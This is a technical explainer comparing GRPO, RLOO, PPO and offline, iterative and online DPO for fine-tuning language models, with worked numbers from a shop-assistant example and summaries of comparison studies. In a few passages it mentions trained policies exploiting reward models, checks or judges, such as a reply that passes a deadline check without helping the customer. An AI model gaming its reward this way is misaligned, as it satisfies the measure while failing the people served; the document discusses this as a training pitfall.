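For the four parcel replies, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87. If we leave out the KL penalty, the advantages are:

| Score | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | Minus the average of the other three (RLOO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1.07 | −2.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.53 | −1.33 |
| 6 | +3 | +1.60 | +4 |

The best reply scores 6 and the other three average 2, so its RLOO advantage is 6 − 2 = 4. Each reply's RLOO advantage is exactly 4/3 times the difference between its score and the mean of all four. Lambert shows that for K replies the factor is K / (K − 1), so the two baselines differ only in scale. With 64 replies the difference is under 2%, and a small change to the learning rate would cancel it.

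Both methods suit Bradley-Terry reward models, because the advantages also depend only on the differences between scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Four replies that score 2.98, 3.00, 2.99 and 3.03 get the same GRPO advantages as the four in the table, though their scores barely differ. The division enlarges small differences, many of which are accidental when the reward model is noisy. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, it also changes how much weight easy and hard questions get. It multiplies the advantages by about 3 if one answer in eight is correct, but by 2 if four in eight are.

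Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division in 2025, in a variant called Dr. GRPO. Lambert notes that this reduces the weight of questions the policy answers correctly only once, which may be the ones it can learn most from. Lanchantin and colleagues also omit the division, as does the definition in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025).

No version of the formula can learn from a group of answers that all get the same reward. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that every advantage in such a group is zero, so the prompt gives no learning signal. These exact ties are rare with a reward model but common with pass-or-fail checks. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained with online DPO, which needs one right and one wrong answer, they had to skip roughly half of their maths samples in each batch. Some systems filter out tied groups after generation, and others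 try to predict them beforehand to avoid generating the answers.

### What else is in the GRPO loss

GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but puts the KL penalty directly in the loss. For each token it maximises

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

The KL term for each sampled token is estimated as π_ref / π − log(π_ref / π) − 1, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to that token. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 when the policy's is twice the reference model's, and 0.31 when it is half.

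The original GRPO then averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, and then over the group. This gives each token in a 40-token reply five times the weight of a token in a 200-token reply. If both replies are equally bad, each token in the long one is penalised much less, which doesn't help a shop that wants shorter replies. Lambert describes two alternatives, averaging over all the tokens in the batch or dividing every answer's total by the same maximum length. The choice can be a single setting in the training software, so the shop should check it before attributing long-winded answers to the reward model.

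DeepSeek's first GRPO run sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 maths questions, with a KL coefficient of 0.04 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. *DeepSeekMath* describes a single update after each round of generation. If the policy and the generator had the same weights at the time of that update, the probability ratio between them was 1 and clipping had no effect. A team that updates once per batch can therefore ignore much of the apparent difference between GRPO and RLOO.

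More recent variants mostly change the ratio. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole answer. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) limits the ratio's size but still lets every token contribute to the update. According to Lambert, companies developed both methods for very large models, where token-level ratios can be numerically unstable, and the methods may help less in small experiments.

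### Online DPO and iterative DPO

DPO needs only a chosen and a rejected answer, so it can use answers generated during training. In Guo and colleagues' online DPO, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt, a language model picks the better one, and the policy is updated using the DPO loss. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the same loop works with the IPO loss.

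Many teams instead sample more than two answers and keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Of the four parcel replies, the one that scored 6 becomes the chosen answer and the one that scored 1 becomes the rejected answer. The loss uses only the order of the scores, so a pair scoring 6 and 1 counts the same as a pair scoring 3.1 and 3.0.

Iterative DPO does this in long rounds:

1. Train a reward model on existing preference pairs, or download one.
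2. Have the current policy write K answers to every prompt in the round.
3. Score the answers, then mark the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Discard the prompt if they tie.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Start the next round with the updated model.

Dong and colleagues ran three rounds, each with 20,000 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. Each round required 320,000 answers, of which at most 40,000 ended up in pairs. They ranked the answers with their Bradley-Terry reward model rather than their pairwise one. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 runs of a reward model, while comparing every pair would take 120. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also samples 16 answers per prompt, using an open-weight Tülu 3 model with eight billion parameters.

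A team can avoid training a reward model by scoring answers with the implicit reward, β · log(π / π_ref), of a model it has already trained with DPO. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) suggests that this reward can be less reliable on unfamiliar answers. Later rounds produce many such answers, so the method calls for caution there.

The team also has to choose a reference model for each round. Lanchantin and colleagues either kept the original one or replaced it whenever they updated the generator. If the reference stays fixed, β limits the policy's total distance from the starting model. If they replace it, β limits only the distance travelled since the last replacement, so the policy can drift much further over several rounds.

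### Between offline DPO and GRPO

Iterative and online DPO use the same loss as offline DPO but, like GRPO, train on freshly generated answers. The table shows what each method would do with the four parcel replies. It leaves out the scorer, which each method needs in some form.

| Method | When the policy writes answers | Use of the scores 1, 3, 2 and 6 | Other models in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
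| Offline DPO on the SFT model's samples | Once, before training | Prefers 6 to 1 | Reference |
| Iterative DPO | At the start of each round | Prefers 6 to 1 | Reference |
| Online DPO | Before every update | Prefers 6 to 1 | Reference |
| RLOO | Before every update | −2.67, 0, −1.33, +4 | Reference |
| GRPO | Before every update, or every few | −1.07, 0, −0.53, +1.60 | Reference, often optional |
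| PPO | Before every update, or every few | Each score minus the critic's prediction | Reference and critic |

Lanchantin and colleagues describe a trade-off between the GRPO and DPO losses. GRPO estimates how to increase the expected reward, but the estimate assumes that the current policy, or one very close to it, generated the answers. PPO's ratio can correct for slightly older answers when each token has its own advantage. GRPO gives the whole answer one advantage, and they found no equivalent proof for this case, so they ran GRPO only with fresh answers. The DPO loss doesn't depend on which policy generated the answers, so it can work at any value of s, but a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher expected reward.

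GroupDPO, a variant that keeps the middle answers instead of discarding them, pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one, so three correct and five incorrect answers give 15 pairs. On maths problems, its results hardly differed from those with one pair per prompt. This suggests that, at least with right-or-wrong scores, one pair captures most of what DPO can learn from a group.

### Reward models, judges and checks

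Any of these methods can use several kinds of scorer. PPO, RLOO and GRPO can use a reward model's scores directly, and online DPO can use them to rank answers. The reward model can be small. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) ranks answers with PairRM, an existing model with 0.4 billion parameters.

A language model with written instructions can also act as the judge. If it only picks the better of two answers, online DPO can use the result directly, whereas GRPO needs a score for each answer. The policy can also judge its own answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes self-rewarding models, which write several answers, grade them and train on the resulting pairs. It also warns that a judge that stops improving may reward the wrong things.

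Reward models can become outdated in the same way, because the policy begins to generate answers unlike those in their training data. In an iterative version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* retrains the reward model on the policy's latest answers mixed with 10% of older data. Discriminator-guided DPO does something similar for preference pairs.

A program computes a verifiable reward for a maths problem by extracting the final answer and comparing it with a known one. Lanchantin and colleagues used a checking tool that treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. The shop would likewise need a checker that accepts both "30 days" and "thirty days" for its refund deadline.

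GRPO's formula accepts any number as a reward, and DeepSeek's first GRPO run scored answers with a learned reward model, but many developers associate the method with verifiable rewards for several practical reasons. When a check returns 1 or 0, the group mean is the share of correct answers, which makes a good baseline without a critic. If two answers in eight are right, each correct one gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25 before any division. The check also means that no reward model has to be kept in memory. Because it is harder to exploit than a reward model, many developers of reasoning models also turn off the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference model. Lambert notes that training with verifiable rewards can go through the same questions hundreds or thousands of times, which would risk over-optimisation with a learned reward. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model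 released in January 2025, made the combination popular.

A check measures only what its author thought to test. A reply that said only "30 days" would pass the shop's deadline check but wouldn't help a customer whose parcel is missing. Lanchantin and colleagues mixed maths and chat prompts in each batch, scoring the maths answers with a check and the chat answers with a reward model. A reply to the parcel question needs both scores. The shop could add them together, as Lambert suggests, but it would have to decide how much a correct deadline should count relative to politeness.

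## Theory of the gap between offline and online training, and experiments that test it

DPO and the usual online methods can learn from the same preference pairs, and under ideal conditions they should produce the same policy. In most controlled experiments, however, online training does better. The best-supported explanation is that a separate reward model learns more from a set of pairs than the policy does when trained on them directly, although training on the policy's own answers also seems to help.

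### Why offline and online training should tie

Suppose the furniture shop has 5,000 preference pairs. It could train the policy on them with DPO, or use them to train a reward model that scores the policy's new replies. Both methods first minimise the same loss on the same pairs.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that offline and online training produce the same policy if each step finds the exact optimum, the policy can represent that optimum, and the policy and the reward model cover the same set of reward functions. The result holds for any number of preference pairs and any range of answers in them.

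Training a reward model first seems wasteful in light of the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Under this theorem, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. Everything in the shop's reward model about the supervisors' taste comes from the 5,000 pairs, and the supervisors don't judge the policy's new replies.

Swamy and colleagues then compared offline and online training on Pythia, a family of small open-weight research models, which they trained to summarise Reddit posts. Both arms used the DPO loss and started from the same model and preference pairs, with the same settings. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst for training. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online arm's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap barely changed when they used smaller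 fractions of the dataset.

The policy generated all these summaries in one batch before training on them, so the "online" arm was a single round of iterative DPO. A gap can therefore appear without the constant supply of new answers that people usually associate with online training.

### Answers missing from the pairs

DPO's loss ignores answers outside the dataset, which may be a weakness. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a prompt that has only three possible answers. The dataset contains one pair, in which the judge prefers the first answer to the second.

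| Policy | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first answer probability a and the second probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b is zero and a is not. Suppose the third answer is a promise of a free sofa, which no supervisor has judged and the reference model never writes. A policy that writes it 90% of the time and the first answer 10% of the time still has a DPO loss of zero. PPO can't settle on this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any policy that sometimes writes an answer the reference model never does.

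Xu and colleagues prove more generally that any policy PPO can reach from a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it. This doesn't mean that real DPO training will find the bad policies among them, but in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that wasn't in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing answers, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low.

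In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object that the three-answer example relies on extreme assumptions. The judge must always prefer the first answer, which implies an infinite difference in reward, and the error in the reward that DPO learns must be able to grow without limit. They use the idea of coverage to prove that DPO can fail even without these assumptions.

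### Coverage and the KL penalty

Coverage describes how well the answers in a dataset represent those a policy might write. Assume that the reference model wrote the dataset's answers. Global coverage then means that some constant C satisfies

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every answer and every possible policy. One possible policy always writes the same answer, so the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least 1/C. No more than C answers can be that probable. For replies of 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, C would have to be about 10¹⁸⁸.

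Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it reaches the best policy. Online training needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, which they call local coverage. The difference comes from the KL term, which PPO measures on the policy's own answers at every step. DPO never measures it, so the resulting policy can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

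Local coverage can be weak as well. Suppose the reference model writes a certain reply 0.01% of the time and the policy writes it 20% of the time. The probability ratio is 2,000, but if the other replies keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is only about 1.3. An error in the reward model's score for that one reply could therefore make the policy much worse, even under a modest KL limit.

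Song and colleagues also built a hybrid method, HyPO, which trains on the offline pairs with the DPO loss and generates new answers only to measure and penalise the KL divergence. It doesn't need a reward model or anyone to judge the new answers. On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than DPO, and it also did better on the AlpacaEval 2.0 chat benchmark. Generating new answers can therefore help even without preference labels for them.

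Coverage probably isn't the whole explanation. Swamy and colleagues point out that adding this KL penalty to DPO doesn't make it match full online training. SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference model. In Swamy and colleagues' own experiment, both arms used the DPO loss to control distance from the reference model, and the gap remained.

### Five explanations put to the test

In May 2024, Tang and colleagues ran experiments to try to separate the possible causes of the gap. Their policies were Google's T5X models, mostly with 770 million parameters, which are much smaller and older than the models a team would adapt now. They used four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

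They first trained a "gold" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the original judgements, used it to relabel the pairs, and treated its preferences as the truth from then on. The offline arm learned directly from the relabelled pairs, while the online arm learned from them through a smaller preference model. Both arms used the IPO loss.

Tang and colleagues also used the gold model to score the finished policies, comparing them at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. They searched over learning rates, values of β and run lengths for offline training, but used a single configuration for online training. Online training still reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, with the largest margins on summarisation and helpfulness. They didn't try to equalise compute, which is higher for online training.

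They first suspected that the gap came from data coverage, since an online run draws on a wider range of answers. To test this, they saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained another policy on them offline. Training on these pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run. The shuffled pairs worked little better than the ordinary offline pairs, except on the chat dataset, where they came close to online training. On the other datasets, the pairs evidently helped more when they arrived while the policy was still likely to write such answers. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which is encouraging for semi-online training.

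Another possible explanation for the gap was that the offline data was low quality. To test this, the finished online policy wrote both answers in each pair, and the gold model labelled them. These answers were far better than the SFT model's, yet offline training on them produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model.

The third hypothesis was that offline policies' implicit rewards are poor at picking the better answer in a pair. The separate preference models classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But a policy's accuracy as a classifier was almost unrelated to the quality of its answers. Online policies classified just under half of the dataset's pairs correctly but wrote better answers than offline policies, which got 60% to 70% right.

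A possible explanation for this comes from the training records. In every run, the dataset's chosen answers became less probable, and the fall was steepest offline. The offline policies widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers by reducing the probability of the rejected ones even more. This improves classification, but the lost probability has to go to other answers, and the loss function gives little control over which ones. Song and colleagues argue that the shift can be useful when the dataset's answers are mediocre and the network generalises to better ones. Online training acts more directly because it compares answers the policy is already likely to write.

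Tang and colleagues also tested whether using a loss that contrasts two answers caused the gap, by replacing it with SFT on the better answer in each pair. Online training still did better except on the chat dataset, but this time training on the shuffled online data did about as well as the online run. Coverage may therefore matter more with an SFT loss than with IPO.

The last hypothesis was that larger policies would close the gap. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and the experiments can't show whether it would eventually close.

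Offline training did improve when the SFT model wrote at least one answer in each pair. Training on pairs written entirely by later, better policies gave worse results. If the shop buys preference pairs, it should probably replace some of the answers with ones from its own SFT model and have the new pairs judged.

Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling is essential. Their experiments show its effect well but don't resolve the puzzle about information, because a model trained on the original pairs supplied every new label. Their preference model also had an advantage over the policy in classifying pairs, because it read both answers together.

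### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues look to the reward model to explain the gap. A supervisor can judge a reply about a parcel by checking its length, tone and refund deadline, but to write one, the policy has to choose every token well, including in situations the dataset never covers. If judging follows a simpler rule than writing, a network may learn it from fewer examples. Online training then only has to search among policies that are optimal under some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies.

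This is consistent with the equivalence proof, which shows that, in principle, each reward function corresponds to a best policy and vice versa. But getting from a reward to its policy takes a full run of reinforcement learning, and DPO has to learn the result directly from the preference pairs.

Several of their measurements fit the idea. With the same starting model and data, a separate reward model classified held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. It was also better at picking the best of several new summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take much capacity. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online stage hardly changed the win rate, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from the amount of generated data.

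Two further experiments used tasks where online training's advantage should disappear. In the first, the task was to write two-word summaries, which is hardly more complex than judging them. A round of online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by only about one point. The second replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words from a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. Scoring by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement, even though the offline policy hadn't reached a ceiling. Another pass over the pairs raised its score slightly.

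These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the theory, but they come from one task and one family of small models. Cutting summaries to two words also changes more than the relative difficulty of writing and judging. The theory also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this in the Reddit dataset, and suspect that it would take far more pairs.

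### The explicit preference model and DP3O

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested the reward model's role more directly. They used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and about 4,700 training prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used a gold reward model built on Mistral 7B to label the initial pairs and evaluate the results.

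Offline DPO trained on these pairs. Iterative DPO used them to train a reward model from the same SFT checkpoint, then ran three rounds, each on a third of the prompts with eight answers per prompt. Zhang, Zhou and Cai call the separate reward model an explicit preference model, and a DPO policy used to score answers an implicit one. They also ran iterative DPO using the implicit model to choose the pairs, which keeps the rounds but removes the separate reward model.

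The table gives their results for the larger Pythia model. The win rate is an average of two comparisons, one with the SFT model's answers and one with the dataset's chosen answers.

| Method | Source of the preference labels | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Original pairs | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | Original pairs and the explicit model's probabilities | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
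| Iterative DPO | Implicit model | 66.8% | Not given |
| Iterative DPO | Explicit model | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |
| Iterative DP3O | Explicit model's probabilities | 74.3% | Not given |

Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 9.4 points with the explicit model, but by only 3.5 points with the implicit model. In this experiment, the repeated rounds helped, but the explicit model accounted for more of the gap.

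Zhang, Zhou and Cai suggest that the implicit model is too flexible. In the smaller Pythia model, the output layer that predicts the next token has about 103 million parameters, while an explicit reward model's output layer has about 2,000. When they trained both kinds of model on random preference labels, the implicit model memorised the labels almost perfectly after three passes, while the explicit model did no better than guessing. A model that fits noise so easily is likely to learn some of the annotators' mistakes when trained on real labels.

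DP3O, or distilled preference probability policy optimisation, brings the explicit model into offline training. It has three steps:

1. Train an explicit preference model on the pairs.
2. Use it to estimate, for each pair, the probability p that the chosen answer is better.
3. Train the policy on the same pairs with the DPO loss, but replace the 100% preference in each label with α + (1 − α) · p.

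The setting α controls how much weight the original label keeps, and α = 1 gives ordinary DPO. Suppose α is 0.5 and the preference model gives the short parcel reply a 70% chance of being better. The target is then 85%, midway between 70% and the label's 100%. If the policy's implicit rewards currently predict 62%, DPO weights the update by 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, and DP3O by 0.85 − 0.62 = 0.23. Once the prediction reaches 85%, DP3O stops widening the gap between the two replies' implicit rewards, while DPO continues towards 100%. The policy never generates an answer during training.

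DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO but about two-thirds more time than plain DPO. Zhang, Zhou and Cai describe its performance as comparable to iterative DPO's, which is generous because DP3O finished 4.7 points behind and closed about half the gap between plain and iterative DPO. On Mistral 7B, with public preference data, DP3O had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 15.1% for DPO. They took the DPO figure from another paper.

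DP3O held up better than iterative DPO when the labels were poor. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O's average win rate was 59.6%, against 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for DPO. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, below DPO's 37.6%, because each round trained the policy on more of the reward model's mistakes. A team with careless annotators therefore has good reason to check its reward model before trying several rounds.

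### Small models and synthetic judges

All these experiments on the causes of the gap use a model in place of human judges. The model can label any number of new answers cheaply and by a constant standard, and researchers can flip a known share of its labels. Using small models makes it practical to repeat runs and change one component at a time. These experiments can show that a gap can arise without new human judgements, and can identify its causes in that setting, but they can't be used to estimate how many more of the shop's customers would get a useful reply.

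The judge and the reward model may also be too alike. In Zhang, Zhou and Cai's main experiments, both follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which real people's preferences may not. When they used a language model's choices as the ground truth instead, the explicit model still predicted 82.4% of them, but the language model is also a synthetic judge. Tang and colleagues' gold model and smaller preference model came from the same family and could share a bias towards, for example, long answers, which the gold model would then score as better.

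Swamy and colleagues calculated the value of the training objective without using GPT-4o as a judge, and a round of online training still improved on the offline policy. This makes it less likely that online training had merely exploited GPT-4o's quirks, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the summaries.

The gap between offline and online training found in small Pythia models may be a different size in a current model with eight billion parameters, because the larger model starts from much better answers.

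### When online DPO amounts to imitation

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a form of online DPO in which the chosen answers are fixed in advance, perhaps because experts wrote them, and only the rejected answers come from the current policy. It proves that this form is almost the same as SFT on the chosen answers, which seems to contradict the case for online training.

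When β is small, the weight w in DPO's gradient is close to one half for every pair. The rejected answers are samples from the current policy, so the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias REINFORCE. This leaves only the gradient that makes the chosen answers more likely, and a small KL penalty.

Pan and colleagues tested this on an SFT-trained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Using prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset, this form of online DPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.8% for further SFT on the same chosen answers. On a smaller dataset, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. Plain SFT may therefore do nearly as well with less work if the shop's supervisors write ideal replies and the policy's own drafts serve as the rejected ones.

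The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary online DPO, where the policy writes both answers and the chosen one can improve during training. Pan and colleagues also found that on-policy data can help. When they mixed in 10% of pairs with rejected answers from the model itself, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With worse chosen answers, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

They found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered most. Improving the chosen answers, while pairing them with the worst available rejected ones, raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected answers while keeping the best chosen ones only moved the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%. Tang and colleagues gained little from high-quality data, but the same strong policy wrote both answers in their pairs. The pairs were therefore further from the SFT model and may have offered less contrast.

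In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) explain one of their results by citing the theorem as if it covered online DPO in general. They trained EuroLLM, a European model with nine billion parameters, on its own answers in several languages, using a separate reward model to choose the preference pairs. On Danish tasks, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points over the starting model, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of it and varied more. They call this result only suggestive, because the test covered one language and online DPO sampled 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

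This comparison differs from those on Pythia and T5X models because the offline arm already had a separate reward model and answers from the policy's starting version, so online training could add only fresher answers. The shop could also copy the offline arm fairly easily, since it is little more than one round of iterative DPO.

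## Controlled comparisons of the trained models' quality

The furniture shop would probably adapt a model with about eight billion parameters, which is larger than nearly all the Pythia and T5X models in the experiments on causes. Researchers have compared offline and online training at around that size since 2024, and online training has usually produced the better model. Its lead varies widely. It was more than 20 percentage points on one chat benchmark, but offline training did slightly better on a set of Danish tests.

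### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. PPO had a modest advantage on dialogue. When they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest tied. Iterative DPO came closer, winning 28% of comparisons to PPO's 36%.

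DPO's safety results depended heavily on the training data. In each pair, the chosen answer was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. Starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the dataset before DPO raised DPO's figure to 71.8%, and also removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8%. Removing the pairs with two safe answers raised it to 95.8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86 because only those pairs had taught it to be helpful. PPO scored 4.47 for helpfulness when it started from the same model fine-tuned on safe answers. Four rounds of iterative DPO made the model as safe as PPO did, but left it as unhelpful as DPO without the pairs of safe answers.

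On programming tasks the scorer is nearly perfect, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. The largest model, Code Llama with 34 billion parameters, solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark within five attempts after SFT. Iterative DPO lowered this to 34.2%, and PPO raised it to 44.4%. On the harder CodeContest problems, the SFT model solved 15.2% and the PPO model 22.4%. The DPO model solved none, because it had begun to write meaningless code. That run seems to have broken down, so its score is weak evidence of how well DPO could do with better settings.

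PPO also needed good settings. With small batches and no normalisation of the advantages, it solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's score. A comparison using only this configuration would have favoured DPO. Normalisation raised PPO's score to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%.

In the same year, Ivison and colleagues published another comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which separated the effects of the data, the training procedure and the loss. Li points out that both studies covered only two or three algorithms.

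### From offline to online on one model

Lanchantin and colleagues varied when the answers were generated and kept most other things fixed. They started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and changed s, the number of updates before the generator receives the learner's latest weights. Even the offline runs used answers from the starting model, so the comparison avoids the mismatch that hurt DPO in the safety experiments.

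Separate models were trained for maths and chat. The maths runs used about 260,000 problems with known answers, and a program checked the model's answers against them. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and Athene-RM-8B, an existing open-weight reward model, scored the responses. GPT-4o judged the chat results in the table, and the AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for answer length.

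| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Not given | Not given |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | Not given | Not given | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
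| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model on every benchmark, but by much less than online DPO. It achieved just over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and only about a quarter on AlpacaEval. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the starting model's win rate was lower, at 27.3%, but the trained models' win rates were higher, at 53.2% for offline DPO and 83.1% for online DPO. Offline DPO's gain was then nearly half of online DPO's.

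In maths, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. The differences among the semi-online and online runs on Math500 are about the size of the standard errors (1.1 to 1.3 points). Semi-online training also did well on chat, except at s = 10, where its Arena-Hard score was 43.0, clearly below online DPO's 50.4. With the older judge, however, the two scores were almost equal. The shop could therefore expect semi-online training to give most of the benefit, but should test more than one value of s.

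Quality depended much less on the choice between DPO and GRPO than on whether the training answers were old or new. Online DPO scored 3.7 points higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval, while GRPO scored 3.9 points higher on Arena-Hard. GRPO's Math500 score rose from 55.7 with four answers per prompt to 58.1 with eight, but did not improve further with twelve. Neither combining the DPO and GRPO losses nor adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers to online DPO made a substantial difference.

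The chat scores need some caution, because training on chat made the eight-billion-parameter model more appealing to the judge but worse at maths. After online DPO, its AlpacaEval win rate was 62.8%, compared with 43.5% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. But the share of Math500 problems it solved fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, while the 70B model solved 67.2%.

This could easily happen to the shop. A reward model for brief, friendly replies might raise the supervisors' ratings while making the assistant worse at working out whether a purchase is still within the refund period. In these experiments, training on maths and chat prompts together prevented the damage. The resulting model scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval, close to or better than the specialised models' scores.

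The order of tasks also mattered in sequential training. Training on chat and then maths gave 54.7 on Math500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval, while training on maths and then chat gave 33.3 and 78.8. Lanchantin and colleagues tested these combinations only with online DPO, so their results don't show whether offline DPO would reduce maths performance in the same way.

### Model size and the missing online runs

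Those runs all began from one model, whereas Li made about 240 runs on four sizes of Qwen 2.5, with the same data pipeline and learning rate for almost every method. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the training problems, while SFT used the dataset's worked solutions.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, counting an answer only if it had the required format. The online method is GRPO with a token-level loss.

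| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| Online GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | Not run | Not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, online GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points but SFT by only 3.6, so a team with good worked solutions would have gained much less from switching to online training than a team with only preference pairs. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO did slightly worse than both.

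Li made no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters because each one needed two GPUs. SimPO therefore ranked first at 7 billion only against other offline methods. The results don't show whether GRPO would have beaten it, so a team adapting a model of that size can't use them to choose between offline and online training.

The cost figures have a similar gap. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO took 183 minutes and DPO took 4, a ratio of 46. GRPO also used two GPUs instead of one, which roughly doubles the ratio in GPU time. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO took only 84 minutes and DPO took 20. GRPO should not take twice as long on a model a third of the size, so something particular to the smaller runs probably inflated the ratio of 46. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO used about eight times as much GPU time as DPO, or $8.40 against $1 at Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour.

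Online training can also make a model much worse. At 1.5 billion parameters, the GRPO variant CISPO scored 5.2%, compared with 31.2% for the starting model. GSPO improved on the starting model, scoring 39.6%, but finished 18 points behind the token-level version, a gap about twice as large as the one between online GRPO and DPO.

### How firm the offline rankings are

Much of SimPO's rise from last place to first across model sizes depends on the scoring rule. Under a looser rule, which accepts the right number in any format, DPO led at 7 billion parameters with 85.0% and SimPO came fourth of five with 81.0%. The strict rule also explains the strange results at 3 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one, so it could solve many of the problems but rarely presented the answer in the required format.

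SimPO may have done badly on the smaller models because of its settings. Li used β = 0.1 for both SimPO and DPO, far below the range that Ahrabian and colleagues searched for SimPO. With β this small, the average per-token log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses must differ by an implausibly large amount to reach SimPO's margin.

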